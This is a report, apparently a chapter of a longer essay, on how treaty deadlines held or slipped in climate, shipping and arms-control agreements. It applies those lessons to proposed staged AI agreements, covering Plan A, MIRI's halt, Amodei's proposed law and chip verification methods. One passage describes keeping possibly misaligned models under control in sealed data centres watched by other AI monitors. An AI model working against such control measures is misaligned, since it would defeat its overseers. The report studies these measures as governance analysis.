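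This perfect record is weak evidence that the treaty changed much. The 36 countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion of that to surplus allowances, mainly in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, whose heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Their baselines gave them limits far above anything they were likely to emit, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow commitments. These governments had not inflated their baselines, because the baseline year had passed before the talks began.

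Two countries with costlier targets avoided them. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the Canadian government gave a year's notice of withdrawal, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on foreign credits. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could escape by leaving or by refusing a new target. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the group would have met its combined limit even with both countries included, because the other members' surplus was so large.

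Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. The latest pledges were due on 10 February 2025, and only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline. The UN climate secretariat then asked for them by September, in time for its progress summary, and had received 64 by the end of that month. About 120 parties had submitted one by the close of the climate conference in Belém in November 2025. China and the European Union submitted theirs that month.

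Submitting a climate pledge costs far less than replacing a fleet's fuel, so high cost cannot explain why so many governments were late. They lost nothing by waiting, and could see what others promised first. Being on time also revealed little about what a government would do next. The United States was among the 13 that were on time, because the Biden administration had submitted its pledge in December 2024, but the country left the agreement in January 2026.

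### What separates the deadlines that held

| Timetable | Were the means of compliance ready? | Could ports enforce it? | What happened if governments did nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur limit | yes | yes | the limit began in 2020 | held |
| Ballast water | not at first | yes, once in force | no rule | reset to end in 2024 |
| Net-Zero Framework | only partly | yes, once in force | no rule | not adopted |
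| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | yes, including credits | no | the limits stayed | kept on paper, with one exit |
| Paris pledges, 2025 | yes | no | no penalty | 13 of 195 on time |

The availability of technology explains much of the difference. Refiners already knew how to remove sulphur, whereas biofuels made up only 1.2% of reported ship fuel in 2025, according to Gao. But availability depends partly on the deadline itself. Refiners invested because they believed the 2020 sulphur deadline would hold, while makers of ballast equipment and green fuel have had to guess when demand would come. As with the ozone treaty's substitutes, a credible deadline brought forward technology that made the deadline easier to meet.

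Port inspection helps explain why ships obeyed the sulphur limit, but not why the limit started on time. The other two shipping agreements relied on inspection at the same ports and were still delayed for years. Inspectors can enforce a rule only once it is in force, so port controls had no effect on those delays. The Paris pledges had no comparable check at any stage.

Opposition alone does not explain which deadlines held either. Analysts expected the sulphur limit to cost shipping tens of billions of dollars a year, and its opponents in 2018 included the United States and some of the largest ship registries. They failed partly because they were trying to change an existing rule, and changing the date in MARPOL would have required two thirds of the votes. In 2025, supporters of the Net-Zero Framework needed two thirds to adopt it, while opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn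 the meeting.

After adoption, MARPOL amendments normally go through tacit acceptance, which means they take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. In October 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia pushed for explicit acceptance instead. Two thirds of the parties, with half the world's tonnage, would then have to notify the IMO that they agreed, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. That requirement would be stricter than the one that delayed the ballast water convention for twelve years.

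The default therefore seems to be the most important difference between the three shipping timetables, but it is linked to the other differences. Members could write a firm date into the sulphur rules in 2008 because most already thought it was achievable. That date also faced weaker pressure than in 2025, since the United States supported a softer start in 2018 without threatening sanctions on those who disagreed.

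The sulphur review was also limited to whether there would be enough fuel, and it could lead to only two start dates, 2020 or 2025. The periodic reviews now under discussion for greenhouse gases would cover the emission limits, the ways to comply and the incentives, in light of the fuels and technology available. A review that broad could reopen the whole agreement each time, especially if the existing limits lapse when members cannot agree on new ones.

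## Do schedules hold between military rivals?

Weapons agreements test phase-in schedules under harder conditions than trade or environmental agreements do, because the parties fear each other and each gives up some protection as it disarms. A country that is late in destroying its missiles may be planning to use them. For this reason, some weapons agreements let rivals inspect one another far more closely than the ozone and shipping treaties do. The United States and Russia completed the cuts in four major treaties signed since 1987, although they finished destroying their chemical weapons years late. Three of the four treaties have since ended.

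### Ten years to destroy the chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they own. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check the destruction. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, almost all of it in the most dangerous category. The rules in OPCW's *A. Declarations* set four steps for destroying weapons in that category.

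| Deadline | Share to destroy | United States reached it | Russia reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | 1997 | 2003 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 2001 | 2007 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 2007 | 2009 |
| April 2007 | 100% | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The last step covered 55% of the stockpile, as in the invented paint agreement. A country could ask for more time to finish, but no extension could run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect.

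India and South Korea, with about 2,000 tonnes each, received short extensions and finished within them. In December 2006, the United States and Russia received the maximum five-year extension, to 2012. According to Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022), the American ambassador had already admitted that his government didn't expect to finish by 2012 and had asked for that date only because the treaty allowed no later one. *Train Wreck* (Koplow, 2013) reports that by the deadline the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia 62%.

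Russia finished on 27 September 2017 (OPCW, 2017) and the United States on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023), about five and eleven years past a limit that was supposed to be absolute. The 2023 date was only a completion date that the United States had set for itself, although some accounts call it an extended deadline.

### What caused the delay

In 1985 American officials expected to destroy the country's chemical weapons in nine years for $1.7 billion. By 2022 the cost had passed $41.7 billion after inflation. The Army had first planned three central incinerators, but people along the routes did not want nerve gas shipped past them by truck and train. In 1994 Congress banned moving the weapons between states, so the Army needed a plant at each of its nine storage sites. Some residents near those sites objected to incineration because of the smoke. Congress required other methods at Pueblo in Colorado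 and Lexington in Kentucky before anyone had shown that those methods would work on that scale.

Those two sites held only a tenth of the stockpile, but that tenth included some of the munitions hardest to destroy, with explosives packed beside the poison. The Army had destroyed everything else by January 2012, and the last tenth took eleven more years. In 2010 the Pentagon concluded that it had a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017 only if it moved the remaining weapons to existing incinerators, but the law forbade moving them. The United States was therefore late partly because it chose to put local objections ahead of the deadline.

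Russia's main problem was money. It destroyed no chemical weapons until December 2002, and it relied on foreign help, including about $1 billion from the United States and $475 million from Germany. Once its plants were running, it overtook the Americans. The disarmament expert Paul Walker told Sanders-Zakre (2017, *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*) that Russia's chemicals were easier to destroy because it had kept them in large tanks without explosives.

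The head of the OPCW said in 2011 that negotiators had not anticipated the reasons for the delay (OPCW 2011). That is only partly true, since Russian negotiators had warned that ten years would be too short, and the treaty allowed extensions for that reason. Chayes and Chayes's explanation, a lack of capacity, fits Russia well but the United States less well. Downs and colleagues' view that rich governments balk at demanding steps when nobody penalises them doesn't fit the United States well either, because it faced no penalty and still spent more than twenty times its original estimate to finish.

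### Why the treaty survived

The other members could see that the late countries were not hiding declared weapons. OPCW inspectors counted the weapons in storage, could attach seals to them and could return at 48 hours' notice. Inspectors also had the right to be present whenever a plant was destroying weapons. They could enter any part of the plant, choose which items to sample and use their own instruments. The government had to notify inspectors at least four hours before each shipment left a storage site, and inspectors followed the weapons from delivery until the empty metal cases were crushed. The chance that others would notice a breach, *p* in the first section's inequality, was therefore close to one for declared weapons.

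In December 2011, OPCW members voted 101 to 1 for a decision on the deadline that Russia, the United States and Libya were about to miss. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required each of the three countries to submit a plan with a completion date, report regularly on its progress and invite other governments to visit. The head of the OPCW would report separately, using the inspectors' findings. The decision imposed no penalty and contained no finding that any country had broken the treaty.

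Only Iran voted against the decision. Its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", according to Arms Control Today's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran had its own quarrel with Washington, but Koplow, an American law professor, also concludes that the United States and Russia were in material breach, even without bad faith. He thinks the United States should have admitted this openly. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) describes the decision as an informal version of the ozone treaty's procedure. As with Russia's CFCs, the late countries got more time in return for closer supervision.

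Rivals also risked little by tolerating the delay. The United States had begun destroying chemical weapons in the 1970s, long before the treaty, because its officials considered much of the stockpile useless in battle. Rivals would probably have been less patient with an eleven-year delay in dismantling modern missiles.

### Weapons that nobody declared

The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes. Foreign ships had removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014, within months of the first target dates and during a civil war. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote. After the Assad government fell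 in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW to look for what was left.

The United States also says that Russia never declared its whole stockpile. British investigators found that Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with the nerve agent Novichok in England in March 2018, less than six months after Russia had officially destroyed its last chemical weapon. Russia denies this.

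Routine checks covered only what governments had declared, as with the unreported CFC-11. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no government used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection may reveal how it came to suspect the site, and it looks foolish if nothing is found.

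### Missiles destroyed on time

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988. The two sides had 18 months to destroy the missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest. They finished in May 1991, having eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

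Inspectors from each country watched the other burn, crush or blow up its missiles. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, two parties that disarm irreversibly stop short of the full cut because neither would have further cuts left to withhold if the other cheated. The INF Treaty eliminated one kind of missile completely, but both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that they could use to respond to a breach. They were also allowed to keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

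START I, signed in July 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear weapons in three phases. The Soviet Union collapsed five months later and left its nuclear weapons in four countries, so the treaty took effect only in December 1994, after Ukraine agreed to give up those on its territory.

| Deadline | Missiles and bombers, each side | Warheads, each side |
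|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Each side started with more than 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and both were below 6,000 by the last deadline. The negotiators had counted the phases from the day the treaty took effect, so when that day came three years late, the whole schedule moved back and no dates lapsed, unlike the ballast water dates. The treaty allowed twelve kinds of inspection. Crews also cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so the other side's satellites could see them.

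American funding helped here too. The programme that paid for plants to destroy Russia's chemical weapons also paid to dismantle missiles, silos and submarines in the former Soviet Union. With the Cold War over, neither government wanted to maintain such a large arsenal, so the cuts were probably less demanding by 2001 than they had looked in 1991.

### How the missile treaties ended

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. The Trump administration gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. It also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the kind it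 banned. Continuing inspections after 2001 might have deterred the Russian programme. They would not necessarily have found it, because they covered only declared sites, but American intelligence agencies detected the missile without them.

START I expired in 2009 and New START replaced it in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers by February 2018. Both sides met the deadline. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so inspectors visited bases at short notice, picked a missile and counted the warheads on it.

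Both governments stopped these visits in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits on weapons. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, as NTI's *The End of New START* describes. American officials saw no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits, but for three years in a row they could not confirm that it was complying with the warhead limit. Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that progress on such treaties had always depended on the wider relationship between the two countries.

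New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year. President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", then told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Inaction therefore ended the treaty's limits, whereas it had allowed the sulphur limit to take effect.

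### Iran's deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The main relief had a condition trigger and would begin only when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the main relief began the same day.

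The limits would then end in stages. The main restrictions on centrifuges were to last ten years, a 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium fifteen, and some inspection rights up to twenty-five. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, except that Iran twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and corrected it both times.

President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. These were objections to the terms themselves, so evidence that Iran was complying could not resolve them. Supporters of the deal replied that Iran would be closer to a bomb without it, and in the short run they were right. Iran waited a year, then exceeded one limit after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to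 60%, far above the 3.67% it had accepted and close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have built up the same capacity legally in the 2030s.

The deal's penalties protected only one side. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not use a veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire. Iran had no equivalent against the United States. It had made its major concessions first, and when the sanctions relief stopped, it could only respond by abandoning the limits on its nuclear program.

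### Late steps and broken agreements

| Agreement | Last cuts due | Last cuts made | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 2012, after extension | 2017 (Russia), 2023 (US) | still in force |
| INF | June 1991 | May 1991 | US left in 2019 |
| START I | December 2001 | December 2001 | expired in 2009, replaced in 2011 |
| New START | February 2018 | February 2018 | suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in 2026 |
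| Iran deal | before sanctions relief | January 2016 | US left in 2018 |

The only agreement in the table whose cuts were late is also the only one still in force. Missing a step and ending an agreement are therefore separate failures with different remedies. More money, proven technology and supervised extensions help a government that is struggling to finish its cuts, but they don't keep a government from leaving once it has finished and no longer likes the agreement. Inspectors could show that Iran had kept its limits, but they could not persuade a new American president that the limits were worth having. Any estimate of how long an AI agreement would last has to allow for both failures.

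The chemical weapons treaty was also easier to sustain after the final reductions, because few governments want chemical weapons and most lose little by staying in it. Missiles and enriched uranium keep their military value, and governments are more tempted to return to them when relations worsen or a country outside the agreement produces its own.

### How common are inspectors?

Most weapons agreements have nothing like these inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, into four levels of oversight:

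- *Verified compliance*: an independent body has access and can confirm what governments report.
- *Demonstrated compliance*: governments report on themselves and nobody checks.
- *Consultation*: governments can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- *None*: the agreement provides no oversight at all.

Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight, making this the largest group. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

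These figures are rough, since the analysis came out of a two-day research event. Its top level requires an independent body, yet the examples given for that level include the INF Treaty and START, under which the two rivals inspected each other. The count gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as a treaty covering thousands of warheads. The analysis also does not test whether agreements with inspectors kept their deadlines or lasted longer. Some agreements hardly need inspectors. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could see the other's fleet, and the agreement is still in force.

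Two other papers from the event used the same database. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements on six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. These scores capture more than a single label does, because an inspection that a government must request may never happen. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets governments request inspections, but that power has gone unused. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of parties best predicts who does the inspecting, and that international institutions play an unusually large part in agreements between adversaries.

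In a further analysis, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the database, argues that whether an agreement holds depends mainly on whether anyone at home is willing to pay to keep it. Congress paid to destroy chemical weapons for more than thirty-five years, under presidents of both parties. The Senate never voted to approve the Iran deal, and the next president withdrew American support.

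## What would a staged AI agreement ask states to do?

No governments have yet signed an international agreement that limits how capable AI models may become. The groups that have drafted one borrow declarations and inspectors from nuclear treaties, but those treaties cut existing stockpiles. An AI agreement would control technology that companies are still inventing, so its schedule would mostly determine when they may build more capable models.

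Two detailed proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China. One, from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would then let both countries build more capable models in steps. The other, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would have them stop until it is safe to continue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a halt and would start with American law.

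### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a policy called Plan A as a year-by-year story. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

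| Year in the story | Step | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Both countries declare their AI chips and admit each other's auditors; large-scale AI research stops for about six months | a deal between the two governments |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling | both governments agreeing to raise the ceiling |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses near the level of the best human experts | models reaching that level |
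| About 2040 | AI gets the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons | near certainty that the AI has the goals people intended |
| 2040 or later | Superintelligence | a method that would keep even a superintelligence safe |

Every step after the first therefore begins when a condition is met, and the scenario's years are only guesses about when that might happen. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario but speaks for himself, makes this explicit for the last step in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks governments should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of 2040 advise it.

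The 2029 step has three parts. First, the two governments tell the few companies that design and make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers. Next, they locate the chips already in use, mostly through sales records and by spotting the largest data centres, which are as big as small cities. Finally, they move almost all chips into data centres that the other side may inspect. By the paper's estimates, this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and a government would need more than ten years to reach a decisive lead with the remaining 1.5%. If that is right, the deal stays useful for about a decade even if one side cheats as much as it can.

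From the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling together by the same amount. Existing companies still train and sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. The pause in the mid-2030s is meant to come at a level where people could control the models even if the models had bad goals, by running them in sealed data centres and having other AI systems monitor them. Researchers would then use these models to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

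The AI Futures Project wants almost all of this research to be public. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, describes two kinds of data centre. In the first, companies would only run approved models for customers. In the second, they would train new models, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure each company logged what it did there. Anyone could see the code and the results of experiments, but a cap on outgoing data would protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

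Publishing research would also help anyone running a secret project. The authors estimate very roughly that 67% of new algorithms would leak under this plan. If only the researchers and vetted reports could leave the data centres, 47% would leak, and if nobody could leave, 14% would. They still prefer openness because they worry more about bad decisions by regulators than about secret projects. If regulators can consult only the companies' own staff, they have to rely on people with a large stake in the answer.

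Plan A also includes a penalty for ending the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's chips, so each would destroy its own first. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The arrangement is meant to keep something valuable at risk throughout, unlike the irreversible steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model. It would work only if both governments were willing to place their most important industry within a rival's reach.

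### Why not simply stop?

The authors of Plan A have some sympathy for an indefinite halt. They reject it mainly because they expect it to collapse, plausibly within about ten years, and to leave the two countries racing again in worse conditions. Alexander points to the end of New START and the Iran deal, and adds three further reasons for using the time instead of waiting:

- A secret project with a small share of the world's chips gets more dangerous the longer it runs.
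- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model that needs a huge data centre today may later need only a university's computers. Inspectors could not find all of those.
- The world faces other dangers that AI could help with, such as engineered pandemics, and a very long delay leaves people exposed to them.

The first of these arguments also counts against Plan A. If the deal may not last, it is risky to spend the years when it works best building more chips and more capable models, because both will still be there when it ends. Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger, verification works and the threat to destroy the chips is reliable. Someone who doubts any of these has good reason to prefer a halt.

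### A halt with no end date

The MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted.

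These limits are low. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the upper limit in less than twelve days, and a hundred would reach the lower one in 28 hours. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. People could keep using the models that already exist.

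A compute limit is easier to check than Plan A's ceiling, because an inspector can work out how much calculation a group of chips could have done, whereas testers have to judge how capable a model is. But researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of calculation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Like the textile targets, a compute limit on its own could fail without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, though compliance with it would be much harder to verify.

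The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and members would disrupt dangerous projects if nothing else worked. An appendix describes gradual steps towards the full agreement, starting with transparency and ending with binding commitments. The early stages would let governments practise declaring and inspecting chips before any major commitments depended on the results.

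The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Like the IMF's transitional period, it has no final date, so, as MIRI intends, it would stay in place unless governments acted to end it. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if it began today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

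### Starting with national law

Some people inside the AI companies also want to slow down, though they have asked for less. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including technical tools and governance methods. They did not propose a limit or a date.

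Amodei joined the call for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, he outlined a possible American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
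- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help to build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

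The fourth element is the closest to a dated step. Amodei suggests starting with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen it. With a 90-day wait, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it for research on future models until 30 May. The wait is meant to keep people in control of AI development as AI systems increasingly design their own successors.

The AI Futures Project likes the idea but expects it to do little on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the project's simulation, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a very wide range, and they depend on how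 much one thinks AI speeds up AI research.

Amodei presents the law as a minimum. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that American states should mostly remain free to set stricter rules, and that a company should still be liable for harm it causes even if it followed the law. Congress has not passed a similar law. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a political scientist told Stanton that President Trump would veto any regulation they passed.

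Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a national law can be enough. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He would rely on American export controls to hold China back while American companies take more care. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months in 2025. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China, but Lifland's plan depends more on a deal, because without one the slowdown would probably end too soon.

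### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The term includes ordinary AI, so the dialogue is broader than its name suggests.

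The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

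These commitments include no limit on AI development, no date and no inspections. On the scale that Wan and colleagues used for weapons agreements, they rank as consultation at most. An incident channel could still help later, since a government that has reported small accidents to its rival has some practice for reporting larger ones.

### How inspectors would check

Most verification proposals focus on chips. A company can copy a model or an algorithm in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from only a few factories. For this reason, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check. Verification work has three stages, some further along than others.

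Counting chips is the simplest task. Factories would report how many chips they made and who bought them, and inspectors would compare those records with what they find in each data centre. Governments could fill the gaps with satellite pictures, figures on electricity use and intelligence. Customs officers and tax inspectors have long done similar work, but nobody has yet done it for all the AI chips in the world. The 98.5% figure is Plan A's estimate and has not been tested in a trial.

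The next step for states would be to accept inspections. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology and could start immediately if governments allowed it. It resembles the OPCW's checks on stored chemical weapons. A country could avoid some visits by letting its chips confirm their location electronically.

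The third stage is to find out what the chips are doing. A chip in a declared data centre might be answering customers' questions, which every proposal allows, or training a new model, which might be forbidden. From the outside the building looks the same. Engineers are working on several methods:

- A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. Training and ordinary use produce different patterns of traffic.
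- Sensors record power use, which also varies with the kind of work.
- In recomputation, the company declares what its chips did, and auditors repeat a random sample of that work on trusted machines to see whether the results match.
- Functions built into the chip itself can record or restrict what it does. Some already exist because they are useful for computer security.

Suppose auditors can repeat one in every thousand declared tasks, and a company has misreported 5,000 tasks. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. Auditors don't need to check every task, provided the sample is random and the log is complete, which the taps are meant to ensure.

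These tools are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is no expert, concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. In one pilot, described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), the hardware engineering company is building a recomputation system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips, which typically holds a few dozen. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a draft design whose author invites engineers to point out mistakes. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups in this field, expects usable technology in one or two years.

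The lack of verification tools strongly affects the order of the steps. Under an early agreement, governments could count chips and even switch them off, but they could not yet confirm that a busy data centre was only serving customers. They would therefore have to leave chips idle at the start, and could use more of them as verification equipment improved. Unlike a back-loaded schedule, this would put the hardest step first. That would avoid a painful final stage, but few governments would volunteer to begin this way. Spending on verification now would make the first step easier.

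Some rules would remain hard to verify even with good equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, finds workable ways to verify many kinds of agreement but identifies severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. No army will let a rival examine the software in its drones. An agreement on large training runs avoids that problem, though some of the data centres involved will also have military customers.

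### Who settles a dispute?

Missile inspectors count objects, but AI inspectors would sometimes have to judge whether a model exceeds the ceiling or whether a company's safety case is convincing, and honest experts disagree about both. Under Plan A, a government that objects to the other's research raises the matter, and the two may then agree to ban it, which is more diplomacy than procedure. MIRI's Executive Council would begin with only two members and seems unlikely to act against either of them.

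One defence of Plan A is that openness would help greatly in settling disputes. If logs and experiments are public, universities and rival companies can examine a disputed model, and a government will find it harder to defend a weak case. A deadlock over raising the ceiling also does limited damage, because the ceiling stays where it is. But a deadlock over whether someone has already broken the rules helps the accused. The ozone treaty has a committee for such cases. Two rivals could at least ask a panel of scientists from other countries to report on the facts by a fixed date, and decide in advance what happens if either rejects the report.

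### Who gains?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared fear of losing control of AI does not end the competition for power. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman considers the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that kept the United States far ahead as containment. Better verification cannot resolve this conflict, because each side could fully trust the numbers and still dislike the terms.

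To show how quickly a gap could grow, Alexander supposes that AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. The American economy would then multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese economy by 2, so after ten years the United States would have grown about nine times as much. Growth on that scale is speculative, but the possibility explains why neither government would treat its share as a detail to settle later.

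Plan A argues that China would accept the deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and wants the United States to use the threat of holding China back to encourage a deal that binds both countries. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a joint laboratory that would adapt one basic model for each country, with the computing power to run it split about equally. This would address the distribution of gains more directly than Plan A does, but would require even more of Washington, which would give up its lead in chips as well as in algorithms.

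A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a president who really believed superintelligence was near might take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. Two governments that each owned their AI industry could negotiate a deal more easily, but Plan A relies on competing companies to keep anyone from gathering too much power.

### Surveillance

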